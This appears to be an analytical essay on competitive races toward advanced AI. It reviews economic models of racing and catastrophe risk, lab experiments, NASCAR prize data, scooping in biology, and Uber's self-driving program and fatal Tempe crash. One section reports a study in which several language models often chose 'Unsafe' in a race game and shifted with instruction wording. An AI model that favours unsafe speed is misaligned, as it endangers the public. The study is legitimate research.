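Economists modeled races like this long before AI, using firms that compete for a patent. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms pay for research, and chance decides which one finishes first. With more firms, each spends less but the discovery comes sooner. Each still spends more than is socially best, because it ignores how its research lowers its rivals' chances. No firm can be ahead, since past research doesn't improve its chances today. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let experience accumulate, and a tiny head start can then end the contest. If two firms can't both make a profit and the follower can never overtake the leader in experience, the follower drops out at once, even though it might have won by luck. It stays in if it has a chance to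 leapfrog the leader, for example by making an early breakthrough. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, describes later simulations in which a leader with a lot of accumulated knowledge reduces its effort while the follower spends more to catch up.

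If AI companies thought nobody could overtake the leader and second place was worthless, this theory would predict that those behind quit. Meta and Moonshot keep spending, so they probably expect either to overtake the leaders or to make money without doing so. The theory also suggests that near-ties, like those among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make everyone hurry.

### A race through a dangerous period

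Gan's model, unlike a patent race, includes the possibility of catastrophe. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal companies go through this period at the same time. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

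Running a model of a given capability adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more, because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower company therefore knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level. Gan adds up the danger into a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In the baseline race *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

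The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which *H* falls if all the companies arrive one month later. In the baseline race *V* is about 0.083, so an extra month would lower *H* from 1.39 to about 1.30 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. If company *n* arrives in month *Tₙ*, its chance is

*pₙ* = e^(−κ*Tₙ*) / Σ e^(−κ*Tₘ*),

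where the sum runs over all the companies. The contest sensitivity, κ (kappa), sets how much a head start matters: each month of it multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ. At κ = 0 every term equals 1, and the prize is a lottery that ignores arrival dates. At κ = 1 a company three months ahead of two level rivals wins 91 percent of the time. As κ grows further the first to arrive becomes almost certain to win, which is the winner-take-all case.

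### How fast each company goes

Each company maximises the product of three things: the chance that no catastrophe happens, a discount for the time it has to wait, and what it expects to receive at the end,

e^(−Σ*H*/*N*) × e^(−*rTₙ*) × (Π*pₙ* + *B*).

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, Π the prize, and *B* what each company is worth at the end whether or not it wins.

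Suppose all the companies are level and one speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier.

- The total hazard rises by *V*/*N*, because only one company out of *N* has sped up.
- The company receives its money a month sooner, which is worth *r*.
- Its chance of winning rises by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a fraction of what it already expected to receive, that is worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

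The company stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition,

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is a hurdle. A company accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least that large. In the baseline *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, and the hurdle has three parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
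|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

If a rule set the same research share for all three companies, only the 0.25 would remain. Each company would take the whole hazard into account, and none could gain on the others. The share that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

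The next table shows what happens when κ changes and everything else stays the same. The second column follows from the contest formula.

| κ per month | Chance of winning with a three-month lead over two level rivals | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.0375 | 36% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| 0.075 | 39% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 14.6 months | 81% |

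Halving κ lowers risk by 26 points, while doubling it raises risk by only 6. At the doubled value, the companies put all the computing power they have left after safety, 95 percent of the total, into research, so they can't go any faster.

In this scenario, the companies' moderate belief in winner-take-most, which falls far short of winner-take-all, is enough to produce a very dangerous race. A three-month lead raises a company's chance of winning only from 33 to 39 percent. With π at 0.5, the prize is three times *B*, so the winner ends up with 4*B* and each loser still has *B*.

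### What investors could do to κ

In Gan's model, κ is a fact about the market that every company knows. Real companies have to guess κ, so their speed depends on their guess. Suppose κ is really 0.075 but all three companies think it is 0.15. They go through the takeoff period in 14.6 months and accept an 81 percent chance of catastrophe, yet each still wins a third of the time because they all sped up together. If they all underestimate κ, they are all safer and no company's chance of winning falls.

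Investors can influence this belief by what they tell founders, but they can also change κ itself. If they give new capital only to the leading company, a short lead brings more chips, which make it easier to win. κ then rises because investors expected it to be high. Funding that depends on revenue targets could have the same effect if the first company to release a model gets most of the new customers. Investors lower κ when they keep paying for the runner-up's next model.

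They can also change the size of the prize, π. The hurdle depends on κ multiplied by π, so halving either one lowers the risk to 49 percent. A company that expects to remain valuable in second place has a lower π, even if it thinks the first to arrive will certainly win.

Common ownership would lower the hurdle further. If each company's managers put a weight λ on their rivals' profits, the same derivation gives

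*V* = [*Nr* + (1 − λ)κ(*N* − 1)π] / [1 + (*N* − 1)λ].

The numerator shrinks because λ narrows the prize spread, and the denominator grows because the managers count more of the damage from a catastrophe. At λ = 0.5, the hurdle falls from 8.25 to 2.25 percent a month, which would put the risk below 33 percent in Gan's baseline. At Anthropic, though, λ is probably close to zero.

Investors who spread their money can also raise the risk by funding more competitors. Going from two companies to four shortens the takeoff period from 27.7 months to 14.6 and raises the risk from 53 percent to 81 percent, the same as with three companies and twice the κ. This comparison assumes that each new company brings its own computing power and that the prize stays the same size.

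Persuading one of the three companies to slow down reduces the risk less than binding all three to a common rule. If one company cut its research to the level the rule would set, the other two would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from binding all three.

Fast imitation also weakens the contest, because a lead that rivals can copy is worth little. Gan models the extreme case, where every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead. Each company's research speeds up all the others and adds to a shared danger, and they slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

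In Gan's model, extra spending on safety leads companies to race harder, which offsets part of the benefit. If every company put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5, each step would be less dangerous, but the companies would respond by putting the other 75 percent into research. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not pace, to have little effect on speed.

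### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets κ to whatever value makes the companies choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore isn't evidence that κ really is 0.075. It supports the conclusion that if development is this dangerous and companies still go this fast, something else must be rewarding speed, because discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25 percent.

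Companies might also go fast because they think the danger is smaller. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 10 percent, the value of a month in the baseline race is 0.63 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality supply 0.75 percent by themselves, so the companies would race at least this hard with no prize for being first. Above a catastrophe probability of about 11.8 percent, racing this hard requires such a prize. Dario Amodei's estimate that AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of destroying humanity spans this threshold, though it is not a forecast for this particular period. A chief executive who puts the risk at 10 percent could run a company as fast as one who puts it at 75 percent, but only the second would need a strong belief in the prize.

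Even in the baseline, how much of the risk comes from the contest depends on how one counts:

| What remains | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 12% |
| Contest only | 33% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the risk under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the hazard needs only a third as much reward to take the same risk. Neither order is more correct, and the contest's average share across the two is 65 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent,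 and the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

The model also leaves out customer revenue before the end of the takeoff period, so its companies are willing to put 95 percent of their computing power into research and serve nobody. A real company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments could not do that. The danger changes from month to month, but the companies, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, can't adjust their research shares in response to it or to a rival's restraint.

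### Rushing at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two states deciding when to deploy AGI, and the algebra would be the same for two companies. The first mover's payoff has the same form as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If *q* is the chance that the AI behaves as intended, *M* the value of the market, *S* the second side's share, *D* each side's loss in a catastrophe and *I* the investment, the first side expects

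(1 − *S*)*qM* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*,

and the second expects

*SqM* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

The expected cost of the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever

(1 − 2*S*)*qM* > *I*,

however large *D* is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the same cancellation among companies that race for something with negative value.

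For example, two sides might compete for a winner-take-all market worth 100. With an investment of 10, an 80 percent chance that the AI behaves as intended, and a catastrophe that costs each side 1,000, the first side to deploy expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and the second expects −200. Each would rather rush than let the other go first, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of market values where this happens the suicide region, which in this example runs from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger because it raises the upper limit, where the market is worth enough to justify the risk, but doesn't change the lower limit, where rushing starts to beat coming second.

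Tan infers that a serious but survivable AI accident would do little to slow the race. It would raise everyone's estimate of *D*, but *D* doesn't affect the choice between first and second place. For a side that considers itself more careful, a higher *D* would even be a reason to hurry.

Dividing the prize helps only if the division is nearly equal. If the second side gets 40 percent of the market in the example, being first is still worth 16 more than being second, before subtracting the investment of 10. The rush stops when the second side's share passes about 44 percent. In this model, a winner-take-most market can be almost as dangerous as a winner-take-all one.

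The cancellation again depends on the assumption that someone is about to deploy. In the example, a side that was sure its rival would wait would expect −130 from deploying and 0 from waiting, so it would wait too. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, so both could gain by waiting. If *q* rose to 99 percent, the first side would expect 99 − 10 − 10 = 79 and the second would expect −10. With an even chance of being first, each side would expect 34.5, compared with −165 if both rush now. Tan compares only first place with second place at a single moment, which makes the rush look inevitable. If both sides can wait, the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to do so.

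### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues' two-state model includes that option. When equal rivals compete in a winner-take-all contest and the harm from a catastrophe is between 1.59 and 8.86 times the value of a safe win, each does whatever it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust". Below that range both race, and above it both pause.

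A lead changes the pattern, because the leader and the follower have different reasons to race. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the model's capability scale, and racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. If both states pause, the leader wins 88 percent of the time. If only the follower races, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. The next table shows the stable outcomes, calculated from the paper's formulas for a winner-take-all contest in which luck plays a small part.

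| Harm from a catastrophe, compared with a safe win | Equal rivals | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a harm of 2, the leader is confident enough to pause even if its rival races, but the follower uses the pause to catch up. At a harm of 4, the follower pauses as well, and neither needs to trust the other, since the leader would pause anyway. A clear lead can therefore make restraint easier than a tie does, if both sides fear the catastrophe enough. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution, but only in the last two rows, since in the first row the leader races too.

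A smaller prize also helps here, because the follower pauses at a lower level of harm. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, the follower pauses alongside the leader once the harm exceeds about 2.2, compared with 3.6 when the advantage is 1 and the winner takes all.

Roussel and colleagues expect that if the states could revise their choices over time, each would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival.

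### Why the models disagree

The severity of a potential catastrophe has no effect on the race in Tan's model, but it determines the outcome in the model of Roussel and colleagues. The two models make different assumptions about a side that holds back. In Tan's model, that side becomes the follower and faces exactly the same danger, now caused by its rival. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and no catastrophe occurs if it does. Pausing therefore makes the world safer, and the benefit grows with the severity of the catastrophe.

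Gan's companies are in between because each one's research adds to the danger. A company that slows down removes part of the risk, but not the part that comes from its rivals. In Gan's model, a company can lose only its stake in a catastrophe, while Roussel and colleagues allow the harm to be many times the value of winning. Executives who think a catastrophe would kill them, and who care more about their lives than their shares, should go slower than Gan's companies would at the same level of danger.

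Which of these assumptions fits a frontier company depends partly on its position in the race. A company that is three months behind and stops will barely delay the first dangerous model, so its situation resembles the one Tan describes. A leader that can test for two months and still release first does reduce the risk. The kind of danger also matters. If every company's models can cause a catastrophe, each company that slows down removes some of the risk, but a company that was going to lose the race removes none if only the first superintelligence matters.

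Tan also interprets recent history differently from Roussel and colleagues. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, and takes this as a sign that fear doesn't slow the race. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm is rising, which in their model brings a pause closer. The two readings are compatible if governments started well below the threshold for a pause. For example, a government in a winner-take-all contest with an equal rival would still race after raising its estimate of the harm from 0.2 to 1.5.

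## Experiments and field data on steep prizes and risk-taking

In most of these models, competitors take more risk when the gap between first and second prize grows, because they calculate that the risk is worthwhile. Real people may calculate badly or care about other things. The cleanest test would have people race under otherwise identical rules, with the winner taking the whole prize in some races and 60 percent of it in others.

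In the closest experiment on AI, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the player who was ahead at the end always got the whole prize of 100 units, worth £2. Because the prize never varied, the results show how people behave in a winner-take-all contest, but not whether a more evenly split prize would have made anyone more careful. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the effect of a winner-take-all belief.

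### A race between two people

Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished the experiment. Each person ran an imaginary company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2, compared with 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

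Only the winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback at the end. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned, while the loser kept the small payments from each round. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a taste for gambling, measured beforehand, would predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. After the first round, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels. The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose it 64 percent of the time, but the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a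 maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference in Unsafe play is not statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality, age and sex.

It is odd that there was no difference between 60 and 90 percent, because the expected reward for winning recklessly was much lower at 90. Take a race of nine rounds, the average length, in which one player always chooses Unsafe and the other does so in every round but the first. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the winner can expect to keep about 47 units and the loser about 17. At 90 percent, the winner can expect only about 12, so losing is better. Some players may have wanted to win for its own sake or misjudged the risk.

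The rival's last move predicted behaviour better than the risk did. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Some pairs may have been more aggressive than others, which would produce the same pattern even if players weren't responding to their rivals. When the analysis allows for these differences, the ratio drops to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

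The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The result is barely significant when the analysis includes the player's first choice of the race (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers examined these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. If the pattern is real, it resembles the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model in which the leader pauses and the follower races.

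### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, again with the whole prize going to the leader. Each model supplied 60 plays. The table compares six of the models with people. The seventh, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also chose Unsafe most of the time.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
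|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance from the rival |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing strongly |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

People varied much more than any one model did. A computer sorted all the plays into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's plays fell into three. People seemed to ignore the maximum risk, but Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when it was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

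The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive, in six versions ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious version to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A person's own taste for gambling, by contrast, had made almost no difference. In races with three to five players, the number of rivals had no consistent effect on the two models tested, though each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

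A model can make a plausible move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested for understanding in another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models in the race, which might have done better. If someone used language models to predict how AI companies would race, the prediction would depend mostly on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions.

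### Contests with larger and smaller prize gaps

Other laboratory experiments did change the prize. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch varied the gap between winners' and losers' earnings and let players damage each other's output. A larger gap produced more effort and more sabotage. Players sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage". The buttons in the AI race were marked Safe and Unsafe, which may have restrained people in a similar way.

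Experiments on risk-taking are closer than those on sabotage to the problem of companies cutting corners, because sabotage harms a rival on purpose, while cutting corners mainly endangers a company's own product and anyone the product can hurt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* summarises earlier experiments as showing that people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all, or when they have little chance of winning. The size of the effect depends on factors such as a player's current rank and whether they won the previous contest.

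#### Motor racing

Races for money offer larger prizes and real danger. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, examined 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. They measured the prize spread as the average winnings of the top 20 finishers minus the average for everyone else. The spread averaged $11,400 and reached about $22,000.

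Each extra $1,000 of spread improved a driver's score by almost five places when the spread was below average, but made almost no difference when it was above average. The score combines finishing position with the speed of the race. Since each race has only one first place, drivers as a group can improve their scores mainly by racing faster, and speed also depends on the track. Becker and Huselid allowed for track length, but tracks differ in other ways.

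A smaller sample from another series, IMSA, included each team's average speed. In that sample, each extra $1,000 was associated with about 1.9 more miles per hour. *Prize Structure and Performance*, which covers 1,114 NASCAR races from 1975 to 2009, also supports the theory that a wider prize spread improves performance.

Becker and Huselid measured safety by counting caution laps, which the cars drive slowly, without passing, while workers clear debris from the track. The average race had about 38. Across all 28 races, the prize spread had no relation to this number. But in the races with the widest spreads, above roughly $14,200, each extra $1,000 was associated with 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of more than 10 percent. Below that level, each extra $1,000 was associated with 5.5 fewer.

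All but three of the races had spreads between $8,000 and $13,000, so the increase in danger is based on three races at most. It also became much weaker when Becker and Huselid included the Daytona race, which they had left out because its prize money was so large. They advise readers to treat the safety result very cautiously, and it is weak evidence that very steep prizes cause accidents. The evidence that larger spreads within the ordinary range reduce danger is a little stronger. This may be because drivers who crash win nothing, so a larger prize encourages them to avoid crashing as well as to drive faster.

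### What scientists fear and what being second costs

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Several teams may work on the same protein in secret, and each fears being scooped, or beaten to publication by a rival. Scientists often describe this as a winner-take-all contest for credit.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what scientists get when they lose a race to publish. Journals require biologists to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before an article appears. The archive usually keeps a deposit secret for two to six months, until publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which a team had already deposited its result when a rival's work on the same or a very similar protein became public. The losing team had finished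 without seeing the rival's result and would probably have been first if the rival hadn't existed. Any difference in how the two papers fared should therefore come mainly from the order in which they appeared.

The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations over five years. In a typical pair, the winner got 56 percent of the citations and the loser 44 percent. Losing made a paper about 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, but lowered its chance of being published at all by less than 3 percentage points, from 88 percent. Winners were a little more likely to come from a top-50 university (28 percent versus 22 percent of losers), so part of the gap might reflect reputation, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

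Hill and Stein then surveyed 822 biologists who had published papers linked to the archive. They asked each to imagine having just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance of being scooped before publication. They also asked each to suppose that a competitor had published first, in the journal *Science*, and to estimate how likely their own article was to appear and how many citations it would get if the competitor's got 100. The last column of the table covers the real races most like this scenario, those in which one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser was scooped soon after depositing its result.

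| | Biologists' average estimate | Actual figure, all projects | Actual figure, most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The biologists overestimated both the chance of losing and how many citations the loser would miss out on. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss when a team finishes its project, which is about 16 percent of a paper's citations by the biologists' estimates and about 1 percent in the most similar real cases.

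Even the 59 percent figure understates their pessimism, because it assumes that the scooped article is published, while the actual figures count an unpublished paper as having no citations. If the biologists' average chance of publishing is included, they expected about 27 citations for every 100 that went to the winner. They believed the contest was much closer to winner-take-all than it was.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the loss from losing the race, *e*, would be 0.59 by the biologists' estimate and 0.21 by the actual figure. Suppose the leader had a lead of 0.2. If its follower believed the biologists' estimate, the highest safety level the leader could keep would be 0.34, with a 66 percent chance of disaster. If the follower believed the actual figure, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.95, and the chance of disaster would be 5 percent. Citations are a poor stand-in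 for an AI company's profits, but an error of this size can turn a fairly safe race into a very dangerous one.

The biologists may have been less wrong than the table suggests. They may have counted looser kinds of overlap as being scooped, which would explain part of the gap in the first row. Scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work over the next five years, and those early in their careers received 34 percent fewer. A biologist thinking about their career could therefore reasonably fear being scooped more than the lost citations to a single paper would justify.

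How much a team loses by finishing second also depends on how well known the two teams are. A well-known team that beat a little-known one got 65 percent of the citations, while a little-known team that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent, less than the team it had beaten. Even the little-known losers kept 35 percent, more than the 29 percent that the surveyed biologists expected on average. Similarly, an AI company that already has many customers probably loses less by releasing second than a newcomer does.

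#### Speed and quality

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether competition made the science worse. They used facts known before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. Promising structures, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The archive rates quality by technical measures, such as how fine a detail the data can show, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

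Hill and Stein accounted directly for complexity, since important proteins might be harder to solve, but this made little difference. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive government funding to solve a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about publishing first, and only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other teams'. The link between promise and low quality was weaker among these groups. Difficulty should have affected them as much as other teams, so the weaker link suggests that competition is at least part of the cause.

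In a survey experiment that supports this explanation, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed to researchers from several fields. Those who thought it very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to an AI company's decision to shorten its tests, although it measures what people said they would do, not what they did.

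Together, the two papers suggest how overestimating the harm of finishing second could reduce the quality of research. Biologists overestimate that harm, and competition makes researchers hurry. But the experiment varied the amount of competition, not the value of second place. A stronger test would be to tell half of a group of researchers that losers keep 44 percent of the citations, then see whether that half checks its work more carefully.

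### From individuals to companies

The biologists' mistake is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. They were experts in their field and had access to the records of thousands of earlier projects. The people who run AI companies have far fewer finished races to learn from. These executives could be wrong in either direction. Investors have more money at stake than the biologists did, so they have more reason to check, but much of what they hear about the race comes from companies trying to raise money.

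The pattern of responding to a rival's last move probably applies less well to AI companies. Players in the experiment saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas an AI company can see when a competitor releases a model but usually not which tests it skipped. The company has to guess, and if it expects competitors to skip tests, it may skip some itself even when they haven't.

These settings also differ from AI development in who bears the risk. A racing driver can be hurt in a crash, and a setback in the AI game affected only the player who had taken the risk. An AI accident could also harm people outside the company (the hazard externality), so the motive that may have kept NASCAR drivers on the track would protect an AI company's own prize better than it would protect everyone else. Most of the biologists' errors were also repairable. Later teams eventually recovered most of the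 lost quality, at a cost Hill and Stein estimate at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Companies can repair many faults in an AI model after release too, but the danger in models such as Gan's is an accident that nobody can undo.

Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. A board can stop a chief executive who wants to rush, and several people usually have to approve a release. Becker and Huselid warn that a racing driver's effort comes in short bursts, while employees decide how hard to work over many years. Still, steep rewards for individuals seem to affect whole companies. Companies tend to make riskier investments when their chief executive earns much less than the best-paid in the industry, especially where executives can easily change jobs. This is a correlation, and it may apply less to a founder who already controls the company and doesn't want to leave.

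The best evidence on how funding affects how carefully scientists work comes from the structural-genomics groups. They did the same kind of work as their competitors, but their funders cared more about broad coverage than about being first. AI investors could likewise reward something other than speed, but funding tied to revenue targets encourages a company to hurry.

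## Historical races for a monopoly

Companies and governments have raced before because they thought coming second would be ruinous. The questions for each race are whether they were right, who paid, whether they cut safety, and whether they cut it because of that belief. The last question is the hardest to answer, because an organisation may neglect safety even without a rival.

### Uber's self-driving cars

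In August 2016 Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, said that Uber had to be at least "tied for first" in building self-driving cars. Otherwise, he said, the leader would offer a much cheaper or better service and "Uber is no longer a thing" (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Here’s Why Uber Is So Aggressive and In a Hurry*). Uber's head of product thought the company might not need to be first. Lyft, its smaller American rival, argued that the market had room for more than one company.

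The belief came up again in February 2018, when a jury heard a lawsuit by Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project. Waymo accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of taking secret files and founding a startup that Uber then bought for $680 million. *Kalanick Tells Jury Self-Driving Cars Are 'Winner-Take-All'* (Bayles, 2018) reports that Kalanick testified that leadership in the technology was an "existential" challenge for Uber. According to Levine and Somerville, Waymo's lawyer showed Kalanick a text in which Levandowski had written, "Second place is first loser." Kalanick recalled first hearing the phrase from his high school football coach, CBS News reports. In another text, Levandowski said he wanted a strategy to "take all the shortcuts we can find", which may not have meant skipping safety work.

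John Bares, who once ran Uber's self-driving engineering, testified that Kalanick wanted 100,000 driverless cars on the road by 2020. Courthouse News reports that Bares recalled being "in a pretty low place" in 2015, when Google's cars were driving 15,000 miles a week on real roads and Uber's were driving none.

So far Kalanick's forecast has been wrong. Uber handed its self-driving unit to the startup Aurora in December 2020 in exchange for shares, and it now offers rides in other companies' driverless cars, including Waymo's. secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026) reports operating income of $1.4 billion on 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026. But the danger he described may still lie ahead. ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) reports that Uber plans more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027. At 25 trips a day each, 2,000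 cars would provide about 0.1 percent of Uber's current trips, so the cheap driverless network that Kalanick predicted would destroy Uber has hardly been tried.

Uber's investors funded its race to develop self-driving cars. In 2018, the self-driving unit was spending about $600 million a year, or perhaps closer to $1 billion, while Uber as a whole was losing money.

#### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so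 it could not predict her path. It also could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had intended it to then wait a second, which it did, to rule out a false alarm and give the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, time to take over.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the source of several contributing failures. The self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager, had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, and seldom checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving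 Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes an email that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, sent to executives days before Herzberg's death, in which he wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

One of Uber's decisions clearly traded safety for speed. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, so the same staff could run twice as many cars. Uber told the NTSB that this had allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of protection.

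#### Did the fear of coming second cause it?

Uber was certainly behind Waymo. Waymo reported that its cars in California went nearly 5,600 miles on average before a driver had to take over, while Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles in Arizona, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). The roads were different, but the gap was more than 400 to 1. Employees told Business Insider about pressure to catch up and bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber later admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", since counting miles driven without human help discourages operators from taking the wheel.

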